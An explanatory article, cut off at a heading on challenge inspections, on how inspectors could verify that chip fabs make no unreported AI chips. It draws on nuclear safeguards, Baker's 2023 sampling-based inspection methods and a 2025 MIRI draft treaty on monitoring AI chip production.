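# Safeguards agreements on chip plants: inspecting and monitoring fabs so that they do not make AI chips

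## What a safeguards agreement on chip plants would have to show

In a safeguards agreement on chip plants, a state would promise other states that the chip factories (fabs) on its territory make no AI chips, or only those recorded in an agreed account, and would let outsiders check. An AI chip is one whose main job is training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Export rules already contain technical tests for borderline cases. Developers need thousands of AI chips to train a leading model, and very few fabs can make them, so fabs are an obvious place for governments to limit or count them.

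No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026, and this year's AI diplomacy has dealt with other things. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026), while President Trump said his country would not be "putting on brakes". In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The same month, Washington and nine partner countries signed a declaration committing them to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports,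 energy and networks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration does not cover fab inspections.

Researchers have done the drafting so far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist. The case for working on inspections anyway is that states may refuse a deal they cannot check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on verification. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that negotiations could also fail for many other reasons.

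### From design to finished chip

An AI chip starts as a design file, usually at a company that owns no fab. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the largest designers. A mask shop, often owned by the chipmaker, turns the file into photomasks, stencil-like plates that carry the circuit pattern of each layer.

The masks go to a foundry, a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs. There, machines coat a silicon wafer with thin films and a light-sensitive layer, a lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto it, and other machines etch the pattern in. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. The finished wafer is covered with copies of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Electrical probes then test the dies, and the fab discards the ones that fail.

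Memory comes from a different kind of fab. Most data-centre AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* explains that making HBM takes good memory dies as well as vertical connections through the silicon, high-yield stacking, heat management, packaging and testing.

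An advanced packaging plant joins logic dies and HBM into one working chip. The best-known method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), developed by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, but contractors such as ASE and Amkor can do it too. After final tests, the chips go to companies that build servers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that logic fabrication takes place roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. Inspectors at the fab and the packaging plant would therefore see the same silicon about two months apart, possibly in different countries.

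### Why the same line makes phone chips

A production line at a leading fab consists of machines and a recipe for using them. The industry sells these recipes by generation, under names such as "3-nanometre" that no longer describe the size of any particular feature. Whether a wafer becomes iPhone processors or Nvidia GPUs depends mainly on the set of masks in the lithography machines.

TSMC's 3-nanometre generation is used for both consumer chips and AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists Apple's recent iPhone and Mac processors among its products, along with phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 now use it as well. In China, the foundry SMIC similarly makes both phone processors and AI chips for Huawei. It makes the Kirin 9030 phone processor on a 7-nanometre-class process, according to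 a teardown described in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026), and it also makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

Verification is hard mainly because machine counts, electricity bills and wafer deliveries can show an outsider how much a fab makes but reveal very little about what it makes. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if TSMC moved 5% of the 437,000 phone wafers on its 3-nanometre lines in 2026 to AI chips, it could make about 100,000 extra Rubin GPUs or 300,000 TPUs. Moving 25% would produce about 700,000 GPUs or 1.5 million TPUs. Their calculation was about a market shortage, but the same arithmetic applies to cheating. If 5% of the wafers declared as phone wafers were really for AI chips and inspectors didn't notice, they could miss about 100,000 GPUs in a year, provided the cheater also had the memory and packaging.

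Finished AI chips are much easier to recognise. If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, points to their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the packaging plant adds the HBM after the wafer or bare die has left the fab. An inspector at the fab could not identify an AI die just by the presence of matrix circuits, because phone processors now have small ones too. The inspector would need to look at the die's size and layout, since AI dies are typically bigger than phone dies.

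### Who makes the parts in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Its main 3-nanometre site is Fab 18 in Tainan, and its monthly 3-nanometre capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to a report relayed by TrendForce (2026). Its rivals, Samsung and Intel, both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and Samsung shares orders for Tesla's AI chips with TSMC.

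TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028, and it is converting some 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, an account of the company's October briefing. It also moves some steps of 3-nanometre production to other fabs when its lines are full, Chiam and colleagues report. This would complicate inspection, because half-finished wafers would legitimately move between fabs and a declaration of what each building does would go out of date quickly.

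Three companies dominate the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of it, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, have only one supplier, the Dutch company ASML. It builds about 70 a year, at $200 million to $300 million each, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

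China has none of these EUV machines in production. Its chipmakers use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which costs more. In August, SMIC was still the country's only 7-nanometre-class foundry and was running at 93.7% of capacity, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). The Hua Hong group planned to become the second, making a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month in Shanghai by the end of the year, according to CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026), which relays Reuters. China's total advanced output was below 20,000 wafers in February, and the target was 100,000 in one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The report gives no period for those figures, though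 the industry normally counts by the month. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has sent HBM samples to chip designers, but no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

AI's share of leading-edge chip production has changed fast and depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's 3-to-5-nanometre logic output in 2025. Chiam and colleagues put AI at just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output for 2026 and model 86% for 2027. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the later one leaves out the 5-nanometre lines and includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. TSMC's own accounts are consistent with a large AI share but don't establish it. High-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue in the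 third quarter and smartphones 21%, but the first category is broader than AI, as Market Business News notes in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. AI now seems to take most of the 3-nanometre output and a smaller share of the leading edge as a whole.

The same four designers used over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS in 2025, by value. An inspector at an HBM line or a CoWoS plant could therefore assume that nearly everything there is for AI, so telling AI chips from phone chips is mostly a problem at the logic fab. But inspecting HBM lines would miss some AI chips, because some chips for running models (as opposed to training them) use ordinary phone-type memory.

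### What "safeguards" means

The term "safeguards" comes from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all the nuclear material on their territory to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors then measure the material, compare the layout of each plant with its declared design, and install cameras and seals. The agency uses this evidence to reach a finding on whether the material is still in peaceful use. It does not punish states itself, but if the finding is bad, its board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. The agency also looks for secret plants, largely using tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker's review of the record finds that the early system, which focused on declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, while the stronger version that followed has had no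 known major failure.

Chip production would be harder to monitor than uranium enrichment in one way and easier in another. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. But the chip supply chain is far more concentrated, so inspectors would have fewer companies to monitor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

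### Three promises a state could make

What inspectors would have to show depends on what the state has promised.

A state could promise that every AI chip it makes will be counted and tracked. This is the arrangement that *If Anyone Builds It* prefers, because it keeps the benefits of the chips. AI wafers on the line would then be legal, and inspectors would have to show that the number of chips reported matches the number made and that each chip went to its reported destination. The plant could openly show which wafers are for AI, but an extra, unreported batch would look just like the legal ones.

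Or it could promise to make no AI chips at all, while its fabs keep making chips for phones and cars. The website treats this as a fallback in case tracking and smuggling controls prove unworkable. A violation would be easy to define, since a single tray of AI dies would be enough. Proving compliance would be harder, because inspectors would have to rule out AI chips across everything the plant makes, including customers' confidential designs. Keeping the promise would also cost TSMC more than half of its 3-nanometre business, on the figures above.

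The last option is to close the plant. This is by far the easiest promise to check, because an idle fab takes in no wafers and uses little power. It also sacrifices the most, since the plant would stop making phone and car chips too. The machines would still exist after the closure, so inspectors would have to confirm that the owner had destroyed them or kept them where they were.

The promises also differ in how much time they leave if a state withdraws. If Anyone Builds It raises the concern that a country could join, build up an AI chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then withdraw, so it suggests tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. Restricting a fab to phone processors would do little to hinder this kind of breakout. If the state had masks, memory and packaging, Epoch AI's lead times imply that finished AI chips could ship about four months after production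 of the first logic dies.

### Three ways to break the promise

Baker divides secret production into three routes, and each leaves its evidence in a different place.

The state could declare its machines honestly and **hide some of their output**. Under a ban, it might log AI wafers as phone wafers. Under a counting system, it might write off good dies as scrap. An outsider would have no standard figure to compare a suspicious scrap rate with, because fabs closely guard their yield, the share of dies that work, and yields vary enormously. CXMT reportedly gets 20% to 30% on its newest HBM, against about 70% at SK Hynix. The evidence is all inside the plant, in the masks, the production records and the dies.

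It could also install **undeclared machines at a declared site**, for example in a room missing from the floor plan. Every record from the declared line would be true, so checking those records more carefully would not reveal the extra machines. The cheater's main difficulty would be finding space, because chipmaking needs large, extremely clean halls. Even TSMC cannot add 3-nanometre capacity to meet customer demand until it has built more of them. Inspectors would therefore look for construction and for unexplained deliveries of machines and materials.

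It could also build **an undeclared fab**, which inspecting the declared ones would not directly reveal. How hard this is depends on the chip generation. A secret EUV line would need machines from a single company that sells about 70 a year, few enough to track. A 7-nanometre-class line can use DUV machines, and China has begun to build its own, with about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Those machines would not appear in a foreign supplier's sales records.

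All three routes also exist for memory and packaging plants, and outsiders' knowledge of these plants already has gaps. In March 2026 Huawei launched an AI card with 112 gigabytes of HBM of its own design, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not say who makes the HBM.

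## A verification plan for fabs built from nuclear methods (2023)

Nuclear inspectors already check plants that make a permitted product and could make a banned one. In two appendices to the 2023 review of arms control, Baker worked out how inspectors might apply the same methods to AI chips, and roughly what that would cost. Baker aimed to show that a reliable system could rest mostly on methods that states have accepted before, and says that this is not a policy proposal.

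Baker's imagined treaty would allow AI chips but require states to account for them. Each government would report the location, specifications and serial number of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, along with the machines that make such chips. It would keep chips of data-centre quality in production plants, data centres, warehouses and a few other declared places. The chips would also need agreed design features, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity.

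*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections for different fab rules, which would cap the number of chips a fab makes or allow it to make only authorised designs. Baker's measures suit a cap fairly well. A rule about designs is harder to check because inspectors have to look at the chips themselves, which most of Baker's fab measures don't involve.

### Hidden output from declared machines

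A fab could report all its machines honestly but understate how many chips they make. To detect this, Baker would start with in-line instruments, which are sensors on the chip-making machines or their power supply that record production levels. Baker suggests that inspectors could monitor what goes into and comes out of each machine, but otherwise leaves the details open.

A counter on every lithography machine would give inspectors a total independent of the fab's records. Converting that total into a wafer count would take care, because each wafer passes through lithography dozens of times and the number of passes depends on the recipe. Power readings would be cruder. They might reveal a line that ran on nights when the fab reported it idle, but would be unlikely to reveal a few hundred extra wafers among tens of thousands. Neither sensor would detect mislabelled wafers if the operator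 reported the right number of wafers.

Inspectors under a chip agreement would also need to protect their instruments from tampering by the fab. They would need precautions similar to those of nuclear inspectors, who fit tamper-indicating devices to their cameras, authenticate the data and test their equipment against reference materials.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a simpler way to limit what a fab can hide. Inspectors could use a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out the most chips it could make. If that maximum is below the treaty's limit, they would not need to investigate further. A large fab's maximum would be far above the limit, so inspectors would still have to find out how the fab used its capacity.

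Inspectors can also check a fab's purchases. Fabs use up blank wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and gases, and if a plant buys much more of these than its reported output requires, inspectors can ask the operator why. There may be a good reason, such as a new process that ruins a lot of wafers, but inspectors can check that too. Baker gives an example from Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Baker argues more generally that compulsory declarations help even when a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one.

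Baker would also use portal monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile plants. Goods leave through a few designated exits, and inspectors examine anything large enough to hold a banned item. At a fab this would pick up undeclared shipments of chips, but chips are far smaller than missiles. A thousand of the largest AI dies, before packaging, take up less than a litre, so inspectors would have to search bags and small cartons as well as lorries.

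Chips could also disappear after the fab has reported them. To detect this, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random from the account and ask the operator to produce the chips. An operator might claim to have just shipped them, so Baker suggests that warehouses and data centres hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. When an owner reports chips as destroyed, inspectors would watch the destruction, or the treaty could require the owner to store old chips until they are obsolete. Watching a fab crush its rejected dies would also stop the operator from writing off good dies as scrap and keeping them.

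*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists similar measures for fabs: human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits. It also proposes chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each transfer of components, including the logic die's move from the fab to the packaging plant.

### Undeclared machines and undeclared fabs

Baker would send inspectors to search declared fabs for undeclared machines. They would count the machines, compare serial numbers with the declaration, check rooms that supposedly contain none, and watch the exits so that the operator couldn't remove anything during the visit. This should be much easier than looking for chips, because an EUV lithography machine is about the size of a bus and a fab could not sneak one out when inspectors arrived.

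Design information verification, the IAEA's check of a plant's layout against its declared design, would help inspectors find hidden rooms. IAEA inspectors look over the plant in person, use simple measuring tools and satellite images, and sometimes use equipment that detects changes to a room or finds underground spaces nearby. They visit during and after construction. The early visits would be especially useful at a fab, because a secret clean room would need its own air handling, power and gas lines, which are easier to trace before the walls go up.

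Purchase records would have to cover machines and their parts as well as materials. Baker suggests that where a few suppliers dominate, inspectors might put cameras in the suppliers' plants and monitor their perimeters. Gate monitors at the fab would check for machine parts and construction materials coming in, as well as chips going out.

These measures don't cover a fab that the state has kept secret. To find one, Baker relies on satellites and other national technical means to spot construction, suppliers' sales records to reveal unexplained customers, and challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular places. Inspectors need to know where to go. Baker examined four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence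 services. In Iraq, it used exceptional powers that the Security Council had granted after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

A right to inspect may also go unused. When Israel bombed a building in Syria that news outlets suspected of holding a reactor, the IAEA did not carry out a special inspection, although its agreements allow them. Baker explains that in practice people consider these inspections appropriate only when the agency already has credible evidence of a violation. A chip agreement would need a lower bar for challenge inspections to be of much use.

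### How many layers are there?

Baker claims at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to possess and use many AI chips at undeclared locations. The layers are at least two measures against each way of getting chips to a secret location, at least two more against storing and using them there, and human sources such as whistleblowers. The measures against storage and use mostly concern data centres, so an agreement that covered only fabs would have three layers, counted the same way.

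The number of layers also matters less than whether they fail separately, because a second mechanism adds nothing if the same trick defeats both. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheater with a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05) of evading both, but only if the two are fully independent.

Several of Baker's measures could fail together. Purchase tracking appears on all three routes, so a state that makes its own machines and materials would weaken the defences on all of them. In-line instruments depend on a complete list of machines. A challenge inspection usually follows a tip, so it is not a separate layer. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence agencies have a 50% chance of noticing a secret fab and that inspectors who visit the right place have an 80% chance of proving what it is. The chance of both is 40%. Treating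 them as independent layers, either of which could expose the fab alone, would give 90%.

Human sources are the best candidate for an independent layer of verification, because an employee might reveal a violation whichever route the violation took. But Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would help much against a determined government, which could employ only loyal people on the secret work, keep everyone else away from it, or threaten potential informants and their families. They expect whistleblower programmes to be useful in open settings such as academic research, but not for secret government projects. A commercial fab with thousands of employees is probably somewhere in between.

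Baker's later paper with Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), defines a layer more strictly, as something that could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. It describes six "largely independent" layers for monitoring how AI chips are used: security features in the chips, two kinds of device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. By this definition, most of the 2023 fab measures are only parts of a layer. For example, instruments on declared machines can't rule out a secret fab, and satellites can't count the dies in a known one. Baker and colleagues also caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies they discuss.

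The 2023 claim is still useful if it is read more modestly, to mean that a cheater would have to get past at least two measures on every route and keep everyone involved quiet. Baker judged that some combinations of measures could reach a 90% detection probability, but nobody has tried them in a fab.

### How many items to examine

Inspectors can't look at every chip or wafer, so Baker uses random sampling, adapting a formula from earlier work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit:

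**items to examine per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)**

- **F** is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the examination.
- **p** is the probability of detection that they want.
- **M** is the number of items that a serious violation would involve.
- **N** is the total number of items from which they choose.

If M of the N items violate the rules, a randomly chosen item has a probability of 1 − M/N of being compliant. The probability that n independently chosen items are all compliant is (1 − M/N) to the power n. Inspectors want this probability to be no higher than 1 − p, and solving for n gives the formula. The formula assumes that inspectors put each item back before choosing the next, so it slightly overstates the number they need. For a 90% chance of detecting a small violation, n is about 2.3 × N/M.

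Baker assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year, and that inspectors sample from 2.5 billion chips and want a 90% chance of detection. If they inspected once a year, they would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips.

That total of 2.5 billion chips is deliberately enormous. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost about as much as the world spends on research and development in a year. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the number of AI chips in the world's data centres was entering the range of millions to tens of millions. With 10 million chips and Baker's other assumptions, the formula gives only about 230 to 2,300.

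The number of chips that a serious violation would involve is less certain. Baker refers to Google's PaLM language model, whose developers used about 6,000 chips over two months. Inspectors can examine fewer items and still catch dangerous projects if those projects need far more chips than that, but they will have to examine more if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

### An illustrative fab

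The same formula works for wafers. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and are not Baker's.

If a fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and 500 of them carry banned AI dies, M/N is 0.01. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors need to check log(0.1) / log(0.99), or about 230, randomly chosen wafers that month. Repeating this every month (F = 12) comes to about 2,760 wafers a year.

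Those 500 wafers could give a cheater about 22,000 working dies the size of the one in Nvidia's H100 GPU, which is 814 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to about 87 such dies. Some dies are lost at the edge because dies are rectangular and wafers are round. A common approximation for this loss is π × 300 / √(2 × 814), or about 23 dies, which leaves roughly 63 whole dies. If 70% of them work, each wafer gives about 44 good dies.

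| Banned wafers out of 50,000 | Random wafers needed for 90% detection | Good dies from the banned wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22 | 220,000 |
| 500 | 230 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 2,200 |

The last column's assumptions favor the cheater. Nvidia's Rubin GPU joins two large dies, which would halve the number of finished chips. The estimate by Chiam and colleagues for TSMC's phone wafers comes to fewer than five Rubin GPUs per wafer. 500 wafers would therefore make about 2,300 GPUs, and a cheater would need more than four months at this rate to reach Baker's lower threshold of 10,000.

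A fab that cheats slowly is just as likely to be caught eventually, provided that inspectors keep sampling at the same rate. At 44 dies a wafer, 10,000 dies would take about 227 wafers. If inspectors examined 230 of the 50,000 wafers the fab makes each month, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 227, whether the fab made them all in one month or spread them over a year. But spreading them out would delay the discovery, and the cheater might have many of the chips by then.

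### When the operator controls the sample

The calculation holds only if every wafer has the same chance of selection. This is hard to guarantee in a working fab, because the operator's software tracks the wafers and the operator's machines move them. If inspectors choose from a list that the operator supplies, they cannot select a wafer that is missing from it. In the example, if the operator leaves 450 of the 500 banned wafers off the list, the chance of detection with 230 samples falls from 90% to about 21%. If the operator leaves off all 500, the chance falls to zero, however many wafers the inspectors examine.

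Inspectors could defend against this by checking in both directions, as Baker's inspections of data centres do. In one check, inspectors take serial numbers from the account and ask to see the chips, which reveals any that are missing. In the other, they pick chips in the room and look them up in the account, which reveals any that are unreported. A fab inspector could likewise choose physical positions in the storage and transport system, stop the operator from moving the wafers, and then check what is there.

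An independent count of the wafers would help even more. If sensors on the machines count 50,500 wafers and the operator's list contains 50,000, the inspectors have found a discrepancy without opening any containers. The sensors are therefore most useful when combined with sampling, because they can show whether the list is complete and sampling can show what is on the wafers.

Other assumptions can fail. Wafers travel in containers that usually hold 25, and all the wafers in a container often carry the same product. If the 500 banned wafers fill 20 of the fab's 2,000 containers, inspectors who open ten containers and examine all 250 wafers have only about a 10% chance of finding any. Taking one wafer from each of 230 containers would give them a far better chance, but would interrupt the line in many more places.

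The inspectors must also recognise a banned wafer when they see it. If they miss half of the banned wafers they examine, they need about 460 samples instead of 230. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips midway through production. This would catch banned chips before they left the fab, though it may not yet be clear what a wafer with only its first few layers will become.

How hard it is for inspectors to recognize a prohibited chip depends on the agreement. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. This is a serious obstacle for a treaty that must rule out hidden back doors, especially if one altered chip is enough to defeat the system. It matters less for a ban on making AI chips in quantity, because inspectors would be looking for large dies with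 the wrong layout, and a useful violation would involve hundreds of wafers. Under a counting agreement, inspectors would also have to check each wafer's serial number against the account.

### Cost compared with nuclear inspections

Baker makes rough comparisons with the IAEA's work around 2019 and 2020, when the agency carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year. Estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. Monthly visits to every plant of those four companies would total fewer than 1,000 a year, so the number of visits doesn't look like the main difficulty.

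Baker then compares the number of items inspected. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimates that it examined another 140,000 items in physical inventories, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities. The upper figure of 580,000 chips is about three and a half times the total of 165,000. Baker concludes that, relative to the size of the world economy, the burden would be less than ten times that of nuclear inspections and might be lower.

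Baker's last comparison is of production lost to inspections. Baker assumes that inspections stop an average nuclear facility for two days a year. Nuclear energy sales were about 0.4% of gross world product, so the lost production is about 0.002% of gross world product. For AI chips, Baker supposes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips make up the entire world economy, which greatly exaggerates their value. Inspectors would examine about 0.023% of the chips, so the loss would be 0.023% × 100/365, or about 0.006% of gross world product, three times the nuclear figure.

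But these figures are for data centres. Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's production without interrupting it, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. If the examination ruined all 230 wafers taken from the illustrative fab each month, the plant would lose 0.46% of its output, slightly less than the two days a year that Baker allows for a nuclear facility. Stopping the line to collect the wafers or contaminating the clean room could cost far more. Baker describes all these numbers as extremely rough, not robust predictions.

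### Trade secrets

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, but Baker argues that states have accepted similar intrusions before. They allowed cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, the hosts opened the front ends of missiles but put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing how they were built. Baker also cites a 1998 IAEA history that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information since 1970.

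Harack and colleagues are much less confident about leading fabs. They think mutual checks on the production of advanced chips may be politically infeasible, because companies such as TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets that the checks could expose. Their governments would regard a leak as an economic risk and perhaps a military one. Harack and colleagues are fairly relaxed about people walking through data centres, where a visitor could learn little, but they consider cutting-edge industrial equipment extremely sensitive because even someone walking past could learn from it.

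The missile precedent is of limited help here because a fab's secrets are harder to hide from inspectors than a warhead, which the host can cover. They are spread through the building, in the settings of its machines, its yields and its customers' unreleased designs. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge the threat to intellectual property and add that inspectors without highly specialised expertise could struggle to detect a violation. The need for expertise increases the threat, since the people best qualified to inspect a fab would probably also learn the most from it.

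Harack and colleagues leave open whether Nvidia and TSMC could prove that they follow strict rules without revealing trade secrets. They want researchers to study whether a leading fab could make even an openly published chip design in a way that lets outsiders confirm nobody has changed it. If it can't, states might have to design and build some hardware together, using older production machines. That could work for the devices that monitor AI chips, but it would not show what a leading fab was making.

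The history of nuclear negotiations suggests that countries might object most to safeguards on the parts of the supply chain they lead. According to Baker, major uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the states with nuclear weapons eased this concern by volunteering their own civilian plants for safeguards. In chips, the heaviest burden would fall on Taiwan. The United States could similarly open Intel's fabs, and TSMC's in Arizona, to inspection on the same terms.

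## The 2025 draft agreement on monitoring AI chip production

Baker's appendices describe inspection methods but contain no treaty text. Two years later, Scher and colleagues wrote a draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. Their draft, published in November 2025, revises an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website. A conference version followed in July 2026. The website version relied on a central international agency, while the revision leaves more power with the United States and China and uses their intelligence services more.

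The draft would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, and would enforce the ban mainly by controlling chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart first published in November 2024, explains why. A state could cheat by splitting a training run between many small data centres. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a site of that size. Making the chips in secret would be much harder, so they would start tracking chips at the fab.

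### From the fab to the data centre

Under Article VI of the draft, a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate monitoring at every plant that makes AI chips or could make them. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging and server assembly to installation in a declared data centre. The technical body would also monitor key inputs, such as EUV lithography machines, so that no state could secretly build a second supply chain.

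Article V adds rules for chips that already exist. States would give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, wait for the technical body's approval, and let inspectors watch the move. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. It is unclear whether this applies to dies that fail their tests at the fab. If it does, inspectors would also have to count about 19 rejected dies per wafer in the illustrative fab described earlier.

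A plant where monitoring is not feasible, or not yet in place, would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body declared the arrangements acceptable, which would give operators a good reason to cooperate. But a fab that also makes phone chips could keep making those, and someone would still have to check that there were no AI wafers among them, which is the task that had proved infeasible. If inspectors can't monitor a mixed plant, other states could be confident that it had stopped making AI chips only if it stopped all production.

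The technical body would also oversee the closure or conversion of a plant, and monitoring of that plant would end once the body was satisfied. This makes sense for a fab whose owner has removed the machines, but less so for one that has switched from AI chips to phone chips, since the owner could switch back by changing the masks. Because such a plant could still "potentially" make AI chips, one paragraph of Article VI seems to require continued monitoring while another ends it. A final text would need to specify which paragraph applies.

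### Stricter rules for machines than for chips

Article VI would normally let member states sell AI chips to each other, provided that the technical body tracks the sale. Sales to non-members would normally be refused. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter because a production line can make new chips for many years, while a chip is useful for a few. Even a sale between two members would need the consent of both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

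This rule also covers sales within a country. China could block an American company from selling an etching machine to Intel for an AI chip line, and the United States could block a Chinese lithography company from supplying SMIC. Accepting the rule would be a large concession for both governments, because each could limit the growth of the other's chip industry.

The text also leaves a gap by placing no limits on trade between members in equipment for "non-AI" advanced chips, which it defines as chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better. The same lithography machine can make both AI and non-AI chips. A company could therefore avoid the stricter rule by ordering a machine for a phone-chip line and later using it for AI chips, unless inspectors kept checking what the line made.

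Article VI would also let the United States and China jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would allow members to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to stockpile chips before leaving the agreement. For example, if members owned 10 million AI chips and each lasted five years, they would need 2 million replacements a year. Expanding the total stock by 5% a year would take another 500,000, so the cap would be 2.5 million.

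A cap like this limits how many AI chips a state has when it leaves the agreement. It does much less to limit how fast the state can then make more, because production lines for phone chips don't count towards the cap and the state could switch them to AI chips.

### Who would inspect, and who could refuse

An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council would appoint the technical body's director, set the budget and approve challenge inspections. All its decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto a decision by the technical body.

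Either government could use its veto to stop the other's fabs from restarting, as well as to keep inspectors out. A fab without approved monitoring must stop making AI chips, and either government could veto the finding that its monitoring was good enough. The threat of retaliation might discourage such vetoes, since both countries have fabs that could be kept shut this way.

Under Article X of the draft, member states would carry out inspections with their own staff and intelligence services, while the technical body would set standards and collect the results. The draft doesn't specify which states' inspectors would enter the fabs, but American and Chinese officials would probably do much of the work.

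Fab owners would probably worry more about who receives the results. Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A yield figure from a TSMC line would therefore go to Beijing, and one from SMIC to Washington. The only real protection would be to keep inspectors from collecting such figures. Harack and colleagues warned that this kind of exposure could make checks on leading fabs politically infeasible.

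### Challenge inspections under Article X

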